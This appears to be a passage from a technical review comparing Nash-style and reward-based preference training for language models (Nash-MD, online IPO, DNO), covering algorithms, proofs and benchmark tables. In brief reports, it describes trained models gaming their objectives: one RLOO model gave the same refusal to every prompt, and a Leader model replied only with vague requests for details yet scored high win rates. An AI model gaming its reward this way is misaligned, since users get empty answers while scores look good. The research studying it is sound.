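| Nash over RLOO | 60.7% | 80.3% | 82.7% |
| Leader over Nash | 50.3% | 37.7% | 36.2% |
| Follower over Nash | 59.4% | 51.1% | 49.3% |

Nash training clearly beat RLOO at every size. The Leader tied with the Nash model at the smallest size and lost to it at the larger ones. The Follower did better, but it generates two answers in turn, so it uses more computation than the Nash model, which generates one.

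RLOO was trained on a different objective from the other methods, so the win over it should not be credited to cycles. RLOO maximised the average of the five reward scores, while the other methods trained directly on the preference function that later judged them all. A response can get a high average by doing extremely well on two qualities and badly on the rest. The smallest RLOO model ended up answering every prompt with the same apology about not discussing politics. Judged on single qualities, it beat the starting model 89% of the time on low complexity and 85% on low verbosity, but only 39% on correctness and 32% on helpfulness.

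The Nash model of the same size beat the starting model on all five, including correctness (63%) and helpfulness (65%). This is an advantage over that RLOO run, but it could come from counting wins instead of adding up scores. Running RLOO on a single BT reward model fitted to the combined votes would have tested the BT assumption more directly.

Training on win rates didn't prevent this kind of gaming either. In one Stackelberg run with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the Leader answered every prompt with a short, uninformative request for more details. These responses beat the starting model's 85% of the time, the highest Leader score in the set of runs.

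Pásztor and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model from the open Tulu 3 project, using a 70-billion-parameter judge. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the Leader had an LC win rate of 35.0% and the Follower 44.6%, compared with 33.4% for a DPO model trained from the same starting point. Without the length adjustment, DPO led with 40.2%, compared with 25.6% for the Leader and 34.5% for the Follower. DPO also did better on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions that a program can check. This comparison doesn't show whether handling cycles helped, because the DPO model had learned from other models' responses and a different preference source, and Pásztor and colleagues didn't measure how cyclic the new judge's preferences were.

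### How much a language model could gain

The constructed tests show that general preference models can represent cycles and that Nash methods can train on them. The benefit for a language model depends on how common and strong cycles are in its feedback.

Suppose three responses are tied for best and form a cycle, with each one beating the next in a share p of comparisons. A model that always gives the same one wins only 1 − p of its comparisons against the response that beats it, while a Nash policy wins half. At p = 2/3, the highest value possible in a symmetric cycle if each person's preferences are consistent, the Nash policy gains 17 percentage points against that response. At p = 52%, where the departure from an even split is about as large as the typical misfit in the Arena votes, it gains 2 points.

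Those gains apply only against the strongest opponent. The fixed response beats one rival by as much as it loses to the other, so it also wins half the time against an even mixture of the three. The average gain shrinks when most prompts have no such cycle. If one prompt in twenty had a cycle among its best responses in which each beat the next two-thirds of the time, and the other prompts had none, the average gain against the strongest opponent would be less than one percentage point.

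## Nash-MD and online IPO on text summarization

In December 2023, Munos and colleagues published the first direct comparison of Nash training with reward training on a language-model task. They trained models to summarise text, using ordinary human comparisons with no cycles built in. Three months later, *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reported a similar comparison with a new algorithm and more tuning. The two papers share some authors and used the same model sizes and preference data, but their rankings of the methods differed.

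### Nash-MD step by step

Nash-MD (the letters stand for mirror descent) approaches the Nash policy of the penalised game in small steps. Each step begins by pulling the current policy π_t slightly back towards the reference policy, using a geometric mixture:

m_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1 − ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ).

Here η is the step size. The mixture is a weighted average of the two policies' log-probabilities, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The step then makes a response more likely if it does well against the mixture:

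π_(t+1)(y) ∝ m_t(y)·exp(η·P(y preferred to m_t)).

This policy maximises η times the win rate against m_t, minus the KL divergence from m_t. Mirror descent works like ordinary gradient ascent, except that step length is measured by KL divergence instead of straight-line distance.

In one example of a preference cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times in three. The reference policy gives all three equal probability, the current policy gives A 60% and B and C 20% each, τ = 0.1 and η = 1. The mixture of the two policies gives A 57.3% and the others 21.3% each. Against this mixture, A wins 50% of the time, B 44% and C 56%. After the update, the shares are 57.3% for A, 20.1% for B and 22.6% for C. C gains because it beats A, which the current policy overuses. Repeating the update eventually brings each share to a third.

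Let π* be the Nash policy. If the win rates are exact, each step satisfies

KL(π*, π_(t+1)) ≤ (1 − ητ)·KL(π*, π_t) + 2η².

The proof uses the fact that π* never earns less than half the penalised payoff, whatever the opponent. Choosing m_t as the opponent makes the penalty terms in the algebra match those of the game. With a fixed η, the bound on the error levels off at 2η/τ. If the step size shrinks as η_t = 2/(τ(t + 2)), the error goes to zero:

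KL(π*, π_T) ≤ 8/(τ²(T + 1)).

This guarantee covers the last policy, whereas the one for SPO covered only the average of all policies during training. It also doesn't depend on the number of possible responses. Munos and colleagues contrast it with a guarantee for a similar algorithm that plays against the current policy. That guarantee gets weaker as the reference policy's rarest response gets rarer. This is a serious drawback for language models because some of their possible responses are extremely unlikely.

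However, the bound is loose. At τ = 0.008, the value in the summarization experiment, it comes to 125,000/(T + 1), or 12.5 after 10,000 steps. With a KL divergence of 12.5, the trained policy could still give the Nash policy's typical responses probabilities hundreds of thousands of times too low.

### The version for language models

A language model can't compute a win rate for every possible response, so Munos and colleagues used a policy-gradient version, Nash-MD-PG. For each prompt, the current policy writes a response y and the mixture writes a response y'. The preference model compares them, and the update changes the log-probability of y in proportion to

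P(y preferred to y') − 1/2 − τ·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

The response becomes more likely if it wins by enough to outweigh the KL penalty. Subtracting 1/2 reduces noise without changing the average update.

This version differs in several ways from the algorithm the theorem covers. It takes one gradient step where Nash-MD solves a small optimisation problem. It builds the mixture one token at a time by averaging the two models' next-token predictions, which isn't the same as mixing the probabilities of whole responses. The weight on the reference policy, now called β, is fixed instead of shrinking with the step size. With β = 0 the policy plays against itself (self-play), and with β = 1 it always plays against the reference policy.

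Calandriello and colleagues show that for any fixed β above 0, the trained policy converges to the best reply to the mixture, not to itself. The mixture, rather than the trained policy, is then a Nash policy for a game with the slightly larger penalty τ/(1 − β).

### The 2023 results

Munos and colleagues trained a pairwise preference model and a BT reward model, each with 3 billion parameters, on the same 92,820 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. At its best, the preference model matched the human choice in about 78% of test comparisons, and the reward model in about 76%. Every policy started from the same 770-million-parameter supervised model, which was trained on example summaries and also served as the reference policy. Each policy trained for 10,000 steps.

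PaLM 2 Large, a 2023 Google model, judged 2,000 pairs of summaries for each match-up, so the sampling error is at most about 2.3 percentage points in either direction.

| Model | Win rate over the supervised model | Win rate over RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 99.0% | – |
| Self-play (β = 0) | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| Nash-MD, β = 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| Nash-MD, β = 0.25 | 98.9% | 51.9% |
| Nash-MD, β = 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% |
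| Nash-MD, β = 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% |
| Nash-MD, β = 0.625 | 98.2% | 43.6% |
| Nash-MD, β = 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% |
| Fixed opponent (β = 1) | 94.3% | 14.8% |

The best Nash-MD model beat RLHF by far more than sampling error could explain. But Munos and colleagues evaluated 12 models trained with the preference model, including four that used averages of past parameters, and only two beat RLHF by more than the margin of error. Those two used β = 0.125 and β = 0.375, while the model with β = 0.25 roughly tied with RLHF. Nothing obvious explains this dip, so chance differences between training runs could easily amount to several points. Comparing the best of 12 models with a single RLHF model therefore overstates the typical advantage.

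The results also depend on the judge. Under the preference model used in training, with the KL penalties included, self-play scored 74.1% against RLHF and the best Nash-MD model scored 76.9%. With PaLM 2 as the judge, they scored 48.9% and 59.8%. The KL terms may account for part of the gap, but much of the Nash policies' gain in training probably didn't carry over to an independent judge.

The supervised model was too weak an opponent to separate the others. RLHF beat it slightly more often than the best Nash-MD model did, but lost to that model directly. If each model had a single BT score, the two win rates over the supervised model would imply that Nash-MD beats RLHF about 36% of the time, but it won 60%. This is a clear departure from the BT model, although pooling prompts can produce one even if the BT model holds on each prompt. The departure isn't a cycle, because PaLM 2's judgments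 rank all 14 models consistently, except for four that were almost exactly tied.

The model with β = 1 was trained specifically to beat the supervised model, yet beat it less often than any other trained model did. Munos and colleagues suggest that it may have exploited errors in the preference model. If so, it should have scored well under that preference model. But its penalised payoff against the supervised model, which it was trained to maximise, was also the lowest, at 93.3% compared with 98.6% for β = 0.125. A more likely explanation is that almost any decent summary beats a weak fixed opponent, so the comparisons soon stop showing which summaries are better.

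Munos and colleagues warn that their purpose was "not to show the superiority of a method over another one". The methods used preference sources whose accuracy differed by two points, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of that difference. Munos and colleagues also say that a real test would need a larger evaluation, and that they didn't try hard to optimise the settings. They tried several values of τ for RLHF and for the Nash methods, but used the same value for all the Nash methods.

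### The problem that IPO was meant to fix

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues released IPO in October 2023, two months before Nash-MD. IPO was originally a fix for DPO and did not involve game theory.

For a pair with a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, let

h = log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)).

h measures how far training has moved the policy towards the preferred response y_w and away from the rejected response y_l. The DPO loss, −log σ(τh), keeps falling as h grows, so the KL penalty can't restrain DPO when every vote on a pair is for the same response.

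Unanimous votes are common when few people vote. If people prefer one response to another 80% of the time, three voters will all agree in 52% of cases. When a pair of responses gets only one vote, the result is always unanimous.

Reward-based RLHF has the same problem in theory, because fitting unanimous votes exactly requires infinite scores. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that it suffers less in practice because the reward model doesn't fit the votes perfectly, so the scores stay finite and the KL penalty keeps working. DPO loses this accidental protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model. The failure can therefore occur even when preferences contain no cycles.

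The IPO loss replaces the endless push with a target:

(h − 1/(2τ))².

The loss rises again if h overshoots. The target follows from IPO's objective, which is to maximise the win rate against μ, the policy that wrote the responses in the dataset, minus the KL penalty. At the optimum, for any two responses,

h(y, y') = [P(y preferred to μ) − P(y' preferred to μ)]/τ.

Suppose the dataset contains only two responses, equally often, and the first always beats the second. Counting a response's comparison with itself as half a win, the first wins 3/4 of its comparisons with responses drawn from μ and the second wins 1/4. Dividing the difference of 1/2 by τ gives the target of 1/(2τ). With τ = 1 and a reference policy that gives the two responses equal probability, a policy trained with IPO would produce the first response about 62% of the time, while one trained with DPO would produce it every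 time.

If a share p of the votes favours the first response, the loss is lowest at h = (p − 1/2)/τ. The Nash policy gives the same value when there are only two responses. With more responses, IPO and the Nash policy can differ, because IPO compares each response with those in the dataset rather than with the policy's own. In Xing's example at ε = 0.4, A beats both B and C, but if the data contain equal shares of all three, B has the higher win rate against μ (59.4%, versus 56.6% for A), so IPO favours B, as BT training does. IPO on a fixed dataset drops the BT assumption, but it still cannot be relied on to find the head-to-head winner.

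Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on small artificial choice problems. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* describes one of these problems, in which DPO overfitted and IPO did not.

### Online IPO and IPO-MD

Calandriello and colleagues made one change to IPO. In place of responses from a fixed dataset, they sampled both responses from the current policy and had a preference model compare them. The loss stayed the same, but its target changed. The opponent μ became π itself, so the condition for the optimum turned into

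π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(P(y preferred to π)/τ),

which defines the Nash policy. Fresh data alone therefore turned a method that ranks responses by their average win rate into one that looks for an equilibrium.

They also prove that the average update of online IPO points in the same direction as that of self-play. Online IPO is equivalent to Nash-MD only for β = 0, though *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* calls them equivalent without this condition. Even at β = 0, the methods differ in practice. Nash-MD-PG adjusts the probability of one response per comparison, while online IPO raises the probability of one and lowers that of the other, which can make its updates less noisy.

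Fresh data affect DPO differently. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the standard RLHF solution is still a stationary point of online DPO. With only two responses, online DPO and online IPO have the same target only if people are indifferent between the two responses.

IPO-MD applies the IPO loss to pairs of responses sampled from Nash-MD's mixture of the current and reference policies. With the same β, it has the same target as Nash-MD-PG.

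### The 2024 results

Calandriello and colleagues again used a 770-million-parameter policy, 3-billion-parameter preference and reward models, and PaLM 2 as the judge. They trained the preference and reward models on Reddit summaries, but the policies on articles from XSum, a news dataset. They compared online versions of IPO, DPO and SLiC with IPO-MD, Nash-MD-PG and reward-based reinforcement learning. SLiC resembles DPO but stops widening the gap between two responses once it is large enough.

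Each method was trained three times with its best settings, and every run of one method was compared with every run of another. The table shows how often the method in each row beat the one in each column.

| | IPO-MD | SLiC | DPO | Nash-MD-PG | Reward-based training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online IPO | 51.5% | 60.8% | 60.8% | 62.1% | 79.1% |
| IPO-MD | – | 59.4% | 60.0% | 60.8% | 77.8% |
| SLiC | – | – | 50.7% | 52.1% | 72.8% |
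| DPO | – | – | – | 52.0% | 72.7% |
| Nash-MD-PG | – | – | – | – | 72.9% |

Online IPO and IPO-MD were effectively tied for first. SLiC, DPO and Nash-MD-PG were also too close to separate, because results for individual pairs of runs had a standard deviation of about three to four points. Reward-based training came last by a wide margin.

The Nash objective can't explain that wide margin, because DPO beat reward-based training as clearly as Nash-MD-PG did. Every method except reward-based training learned from the pairwise preference model, so the gap could come from a better source of preferences.

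Another possible cause is how Calandriello and colleagues chose the settings. They picked the reward-based policy from six values of τ after 10,000 steps, by how well it did against the supervised model. For the other methods, they tried five values of τ and 15 checkpoints over 30,000 steps, and kept whichever did best against that reward-based policy. They also tried two values of β for the mixture methods. The winning methods therefore had longer training and far more candidates than the baseline, and were selected specifically for beating it.

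The comparison between online IPO and online DPO is much better controlled. Both learned from the same preference model, with the same kind of fresh samples and a similar search over settings, and IPO won 60.8% of the time. This supports the IPO loss on this task, but IPO may have won because it regularises more strongly. When Calandriello and colleagues varied τ, the two methods behaved very similarly at small values, but IPO's performance fell much faster at large ones. The PaLM 2 verdicts also provide little evidence that a single score was inadequate. Multiplying the odds of IPO beating DPO by the odds of DPO beating reward-based training gives a predicted win rate of 81% for IPO over reward-based training, close to the actual 79%.

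Calandriello and colleagues conclude that online IPO and IPO-MD came closer to a Nash optimum than the other methods. Outperforming five other methods doesn't establish this, and the reported settings are hard to reconcile with it. The best τ for online IPO was 1. A Nash policy with τ = 1 can make a response at most e (about 2.7) times as likely as it is under the reference policy. Its win rate against any opponent is therefore at most about 2.7 times the reference policy's win rate against the same opponent.

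In the 2023 experiment, the supervised model won only 1% of its comparisons with RLHF, which would limit the Nash policy for τ = 1 to under 3%. Online IPO won 79% of its comparisons with the 2024 baseline. That baseline was a different model, but the supervised model would have had to beat it at least 29% of the time for the Nash policy to reach 79%. Either the trained policy was far from the Nash policy, or the code applied the penalty on a different scale from the formula.

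Online versions of both DPO and IPO did much better than the versions trained on a fixed dataset. Calandriello and colleagues point out that their setup strongly favoured fresh samples, because the starting model could already write good summaries. They also acknowledge that their results cover only one task and a small model.

### Why the rankings differ

In the 2023 experiment, Nash-MD with β = 0.125 beat self-play 59.2% of the time. In 2024, online IPO, whose average update is the same as self-play's, beat Nash-MD with the same β 62.1% of the time. Munos and colleagues suggest that tuning explains the reversal, since they used the same settings for all their Nash methods, while the later study tuned each method separately.

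The hyperparameters support this explanation, but also raise doubts about how well Nash-MD was tuned in 2024. Its reported τ of 0.008 is the same as in 2023 and falls outside the search range of 0.1 to 10 given in the later paper. Its learning rate was also less than a third of the other methods'. Tuning may therefore also explain part of online IPO's lead over Nash-MD.

The mixture seemed to add about nine points over self-play in 2023, but this benefit also disappeared in 2024, when IPO-MD did no better than online IPO. Calandriello and colleagues found that some mixing usually helped at a lower learning rate, so the mixture may mainly compensate for settings that aren't ideal.

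Nash-MD's win rate over reward-based training rose from 59.8% to 72.9% between the two studies, although both used the same τ, β, model sizes and preference data. Other changes in the setup account for the 13-point increase, which is larger than Nash-MD's lead over RLHF in 2023.

### What later work found

The models in both experiments were small and the judge is long out of date, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, but later work still draws on the algorithms. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) extends IPO to training under explicit constraints, and other researchers have used Nash-MD and online IPO as baselines for newer Nash algorithms.

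Zhou and colleagues provide evidence that Nash-MD's weakness came from its policy-gradient version, Nash-MD-PG. They rewrote the original Nash-MD update as an online IPO loss and compared it with the Nash-MD-PG implementation in TRL, a widely used open-source training library. The policy was a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, and the prompts came from a safety dataset. At their best checkpoints, Nash-MD-PG beat the reference policy 55% of the time, while online IPO and the rewritten Nash-MD each beat it 73% of the time. In direct comparisons, the rewritten Nash-MD beat Nash-MD-PG about 70% of the time and beat online IPO 52% to 54% of the time.

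In small games where every quantity could be computed exactly, Nash-MD levelled off at a fixed distance from the equilibrium, as the theorem predicts for a constant step size. Nash-MD-PG converged only when the KL penalty was large. Pásztor and colleagues used Nash-MD-PG for the Nash training described earlier, so their results may understate what Nash training could achieve with a better implementation.

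The same preference model supplied the training signal and judged the language-model results. In 2023, self-play looked much better under that kind of evaluation than under an independent judge. Zhou and colleagues also didn't include a BT baseline, so their experiment compares Nash methods only with one another.

They describe their preference model as non-transitive because MPO, another Nash method, beat Nash-MD directly but beat the reference policy less often than Nash-MD did. Both methods beat the reference policy, however, so the results don't form a cycle. The ranking MPO, Nash-MD, reference policy is consistent with all the majority results.

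## Direct Nash Optimization and its re-implementation

The summarization experiments trained small models on one narrow task. *Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, April 2024) applied Nash training to general chat. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model reached a 33% length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, then the best result for a model of its size. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, November 2026) presented what appears to be the first independent re-implementation.

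The theoretical form of Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) seeks a Nash policy. All the results came from the practical form, which is essentially DPO repeated in rounds.

### The algorithm in theory

Each iteration starts from the current policy π_t and looks for the policy π that maximises

P(π preferred to π_t) − λ·KL(π, π_t).

Here π_t replaces the fixed reference policy of ordinary RLHF, and λ plays the role of τ. The solution has the familiar form

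π_(t+1)(y) ∝ π_t(y)·exp(P(y preferred to π_t)/λ).

This update can't make the policy worse than its predecessor. Keeping π_t would score exactly 1/2, because a policy ties with itself and incurs no penalty. The best policy, π_(t+1), scores at least as much, so it beats π_t with probability at least 1/2 + λ·KL(π_(t+1), π_t).

However, beating the previous policy every time doesn't necessarily lead to a Nash policy. In a cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times in three, an update with λ = 1 changes a policy of 60% A, 20% B and 20% C to 59.9% A, 18.7% B and 21.4% C. The new policy beats the old one 50.2% of the time, but its KL divergence from the Nash policy rises slightly, from 0.1446 to 0.1455. Every exact update in a symmetric cycle has both effects unless the policy is already at the equilibrium.

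As with SPO, the Nash guarantee covers an equal mixture of all the policies produced during training. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* that after T of these updates, with a suitable λ, the mixture's duality gap is at most 4·√(D/T), where D is the largest possible KL divergence from the starting policy. If the starting model assigns a response probability e^(−100), a policy that always gives that response has a divergence of 100, and many long responses are less likely than that. Even with D = 100, the bound would require 160,000 iterations to guarantee a gap of 0.1, while the DNO experiments used between three and six.

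To carry out an update, DNO fits the policy to pairs of responses. For responses y and y', the target is

σ(P(y preferred to π_t) − P(y' preferred to π_t)),

and the policy's prediction is

σ(λ·log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − λ·log(π(y')/π_t(y'))).

Training minimises the cross-entropy between the two, and they match when π is the updated policy. The logistic function only puts both differences on the same scale, so the loss doesn't require the BT model to hold. The pairs can come from any source, including a stronger model.

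### The algorithm in practice

Measuring every response's win rate against the current policy would take too many comparisons. In practice, Rosset and colleagues ran each iteration as follows:

1. The current model (the student) writes five responses to each prompt, and GPT-4 Turbo (the teacher) supplies a sixth.
2. GPT-4 Turbo reads all six together and rates each on a six-point scale.
3. A response rated 5 or 6 can be the winner of a pair. The loser must score at least two points lower, or one point lower if the winner came from the student.
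4. The student trains on these pairs with the DPO loss, using π_t as the reference policy. Some pairs from earlier iterations go back into the mix.

The first departure from the theory is in the labels. In the theory, the target for a pair is σ of the difference between the two responses' win rates. That difference is at most 1, so the target can't exceed σ(1), or 73%. If one response beats the current policy 80% of the time and the other 30%, the target is 62%. The DPO loss sets the target for every pair to 100%, so it keeps raising the preferred response's probability relative to the other's.

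Rosset and colleagues justify this by noting that multiplying the win rates and λ by the same constant leaves the ideal policy unchanged. In this example, a constant of 5.9 would raise the target to 95%, close enough to 100% for the DPO loss to be a reasonable approximation. Pairs with a larger difference in win rate need a smaller constant, so the algorithm keeps only pairs with a large gap. But it measures the gap in rating points, and Tsai and colleagues point out that nobody has checked what difference in win rate a two-point gap corresponds to.

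The ratings are a more serious departure. Rosset and colleagues describe GPT-4 Turbo as a "best-effort general preference model" because it rates the responses side by side. However, it gives each response a single score, and the higher-scoring response wins every pair. It also rates the responses to each prompt only once, since each iteration uses a separate set of prompts. The training pairs for a prompt therefore can't form a cycle, even if GPT-4 Turbo's direct comparisons would.

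Rosset and colleagues also replace the mixture of policies with the single checkpoint that performs best on validation data, because deploying a mixture of every version would be unrealistic.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that practical DNO is an iterative version of DPO, since its loss is identical. Rosset and colleagues acknowledge the similarity and argue that a carefully designed iterative DPO could approach the Nash equilibrium of any preference function. That might be possible if the labels came from win rates against the current policy, but practical DNO gives each response a single rating, so it cannot learn cyclic preferences. Practical DNO mainly changes the training procedure. It also adds a strong teacher, whose answers and ratings could improve a model under almost any objective.

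### The 33% result

The starting model was Orca-2.5, a version of Mistral 7B that Microsoft had trained on example answers. Most runs used about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, while the largest used about 600,000 from several datasets.

| Training | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Average length in characters | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 10.76% | 6.99% | 1,174 | 6.88 |
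| Offline DPO, four epochs | 19.49% | 18.22% | 1,884 | 7.38 |
| DNO, three iterations | 22.59% | 24.97% | 2,228 | 7.48 |
| DNO's pairs, pooled for one offline run | 18.58% | 18.28% | 1,907 | 7.70 |
| DNO, six iterations, ten times the prompts | 33.05% | 34.38% | 2,683 | 6.97 |

The paper's abstract gives the gain as 26 points, from 7% to 33%, but this compares a raw win rate at the start with a length-controlled one at the end. The length-controlled gain was 22.3 points. Part of that gain didn't require preferences, since two more epochs of training on example answers raised the starting model from 10.76% to 15.90%.

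On the same prompts, DNO beat offline DPO by only 3.1 points after length control. The rest of the difference between 19% and 33% came with ten times as many prompts and twice as many iterations, and Rosset and colleagues didn't run a DPO baseline at that scale.

The most informative comparison in the paper is between the iterative run and a pooled run. For the pooled run, Rosset and colleagues collected all the pairs from three DNO iterations, shuffled them, and trained the original model on them in one pass. The loss and the pairs were the same as in the iterative run, but the LC win rate on AlpacaEval was four points lower. This suggests that updating the model in stages, with fresh responses each time, helped. However, the pooled run scored higher on MT-Bench. Rosset and colleagues trust AlpacaEval more because MT-Bench has only 80 questions.

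Other measures didn't improve as much as the headline result. The largest run raised the MT-Bench score by only 0.09. In the three-iteration run, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell from 63.5% to 54.2%, although the average across six standard tests rose by about two points.

### The 2026 re-implementation

Tsai and colleagues at Synopsys, a chip-design software company, ran their experiments in 2024, starting from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1. They switched to GPT-4o as both teacher and judge, and compared each model against GPT-4o and the older GPT-4-0613. Their scores are therefore not comparable with those of Rosset and colleagues or with the public leaderboard.

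| Model | LC win rate against GPT-4o | Raw win rate against GPT-4o | LC win rate against GPT-4-0613 | Raw win rate against GPT-4-0613 | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, untrained | 31.7% | 35.5% | 49.6% | 62.2% | 2,237 |
| Llama 8B, offline DPO | 37.0% | 37.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 2,173 |
| Llama 8B, DNO, one iteration | 39.0% | 43.0% | 61.4% | 68.5% | 3,281 |
| Llama 8B, DNO, three iterations | 45.3% | 48.3% | 70.2% | 74.6% | 3,786 |
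| Mistral 7B, untrained | 6.8% | 5.5% | 18.4% | 18.7% | 1,375 |
| Mistral 7B, offline DPO | 7.1% | 5.9% | 23.3% | 24.6% | 1,465 |
| Mistral 7B, DNO, three iterations | 18.4% | 18.5% | 38.2% | 37.9% | 7,506 |

The recipe clearly raises this kind of score on other base models too. For Llama, DNO's raw score against GPT-4o is about four standard errors higher than offline DPO's, so the choice of test prompts is unlikely to explain the difference. Tsai and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so the variation in scores between training runs is unknown.

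DNO's lead over offline DPO still isn't evidence for a Nash objective, because both methods used the DPO loss but different data. Offline DPO trained on UltraFeedback's existing responses, many of them from weak 2023 models, rated by GPT-4. DNO trained on the student's own fresh responses and GPT-4o's answers, rated by GPT-4o. DNO also updated its reference policy after every iteration.

The tuned 8-billion-parameter model also outscored Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which had a 41.4% LC win rate against GPT-4o. Tsai and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from this result. On the public leaderboard, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained with SimPO, a DPO variant that keeps the BT assumption, scored 44.7%, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 34.4%. A small model can therefore outscore a much larger one on this benchmark without a general-preference method.

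Tsai and colleagues also tested online DPO and SPPO as baselines. Online DPO applies the DPO loss to fresh pairs, while SPPO is a self-play method that adjusts each response's log-probability to match its estimated win rate. Against GPT-4o, online DPO reached an LC win rate of 29.9% and SPPO reached 31.3%, both below the 31.7% the model scored before training.

A method that fails to improve its starting model has probably not been tested fairly. Tsai and colleagues tried only two learning rates for each method and tuned nothing else for these two. The choice of learning rate alone changed win rates against GPT-4-0613 by 5 to 10 points. Zhang and colleagues got an LC win rate of 38.5% with SPPO from a Llama 3 model, using a different preference source and judge, so the method can produce strong scores. Tsai and colleagues draw no conclusions about either method from their runs. The lack of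 a well-tuned online DPO baseline is a significant gap, because it would have shown whether DNO's extra steps improve on fresh data alone.

### Self-play or the teacher's answers

Tsai and colleagues ran ablations on Llama that give some idea of what produced the gain. The ablations used a slightly different configuration from the main experiment, so they have their own reference run.

| Version of DNO | LC win rate against GPT-4o | Raw win rate against GPT-4o | Average length in characters |
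|---|---|---|---|
| Full, five student responses per prompt | 43.9% | 41.8% | 5,324 |
| One student response per prompt | 44.9% | 39.7% | 3,251 |
| No teacher answers | 37.0% | 40.9% | 2,648 |
| Teacher's answer always wins | 35.2% | 42.0% | 3,207 |
| Only pairs that the teacher's answer wins | 38.0% | 38.6% | 4,802 |

Removing the teacher's answers lowered the LC win rate by 6.9 points, to the level of offline DPO. The student still learned from comparisons between its own responses, which is the part of the algorithm that corresponds to self-play.

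The run with one student response per prompt had no student-against-student pairs, because the only other response was the teacher's. It trained on about a tenth as many pairs as the full version, yet its LC win rate was a point higher. By this measure, the improvement came from the teacher's answers, and self-play added nothing noticeable.

The five raw win rates are much less clear, since they all lie between 38.6% and 42.0%, a range that sampling error could largely explain. Removing the teacher's answers lowered the raw win rate by less than a point here. Against GPT-4-0613, it raised the raw win rate by 1.9 points but lowered the LC win rate by 14.1. How important the teacher's answers appear therefore depends on the length adjustment.

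Both studies found that the student benefits from pairs in which its own response beats the teacher's. In the original experiments, leaving out these pairs lowered the LC win rate by 1.0 point and the raw win rate by 5.8 points. In the re-implementation, the drops were 5.9 and 3.2 points. Such pairs become more common as the student improves, and a rule that always prefers the teacher would mislabel them.

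Differences of this size need caution. Tsai and colleagues tested different rating gaps with separate scripts and a cap on training steps. In those tests, the version with DNO's usual two-point gap scored 37.7%, 6.2 points below the full version in the table. This drop is nearly as large as the effect of removing the teacher's answers, even though it comes from changes that weren't supposed to affect the score.

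Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that none of these experiments tested cyclic preferences. They could have done so by training one model on direct pairwise verdicts and another on ratings from the same judge, using prompts where the verdicts were known to cycle.

### One model as teacher, judge and opponent

In the main re-implementation runs, GPT-4o wrote the teacher's answers, rated the training responses, judged the final models and served as one of their opponents. GPT-4 Turbo filled all four roles in the original study. A high win rate shows that the student learned to produce answers its teacher prefers, but an independent judge may disagree, as happened with self-play in the 2023 summarization experiment.

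Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured a related bias in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained separate student models to imitate each set of answers. They compared the students in pairs on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, using the models that had written each pair's training answers as judges.

The preference leakage score measures how much two judges favour their own students. Each student's result is the amount by which its win rate under its related judge exceeds its average win rate under both judges, as a percentage of that average. The score is the mean of the two students' results. If each student wins 60% of comparisons under its related judge and 40% under the other, its average is 50% and the score is 20%.

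| Teachers and judges | Score with Mistral-7B students | Score with Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

In a symmetric contest, a score of 23.6% means that a student wins 62% of the time when its own teacher is the judge and 38% when the other teacher is, so the choice of judge alone can reverse the result. Li and colleagues also found the largest bias in the smallest students, perhaps because small models mostly pick up surface features such as formatting. This is a concern because research on general-preference methods relies heavily on models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

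The near-zero score for GPT-4o and Llama doesn't prove that those judges are unbiased, because the score compares two judges with each other and can't detect a preference they share. A judge from a different company may still prefer much the same responses as the teacher.

This bias would affect the comparison between DNO and offline DPO, because only DNO learned from GPT-4o's answers. In the re-implementation, those answers were the winners in 23% to 67% of the new pairs, depending on the iteration. Part of DNO's 8.3-point lead could therefore come from sounding like GPT-4o, though the size of this effect is unknown. Li and colleagues' main experiment trained students to imitate the teacher directly, which probably transfers its style more strongly than preference pairs do.

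Tsai and colleagues ran a partial check by having Llama 3.1 70B rate the responses. The student gained 8.4 points of LC win rate against GPT-4o, compared with 13.6 when GPT-4o rated them. Less leakage could explain the smaller gain, but so could less accurate ratings. They also didn't record which model had written the teacher's answers in that run, and GPT-4o was still the judge.

### What length control can and can't fix

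DNO made responses longer in both studies. In the original three-iteration run, the student's training responses averaged 162 words at the start, 671 after one iteration and 361 after two. Rosset and colleagues regarded the jump to 671 as "wasted computation optimizing towards a spurious signal". In the re-implementation, Mistral's answers grew more than fivefold, to 7,506 characters, even though the rating instructions allowed the top marks only for concise answers.

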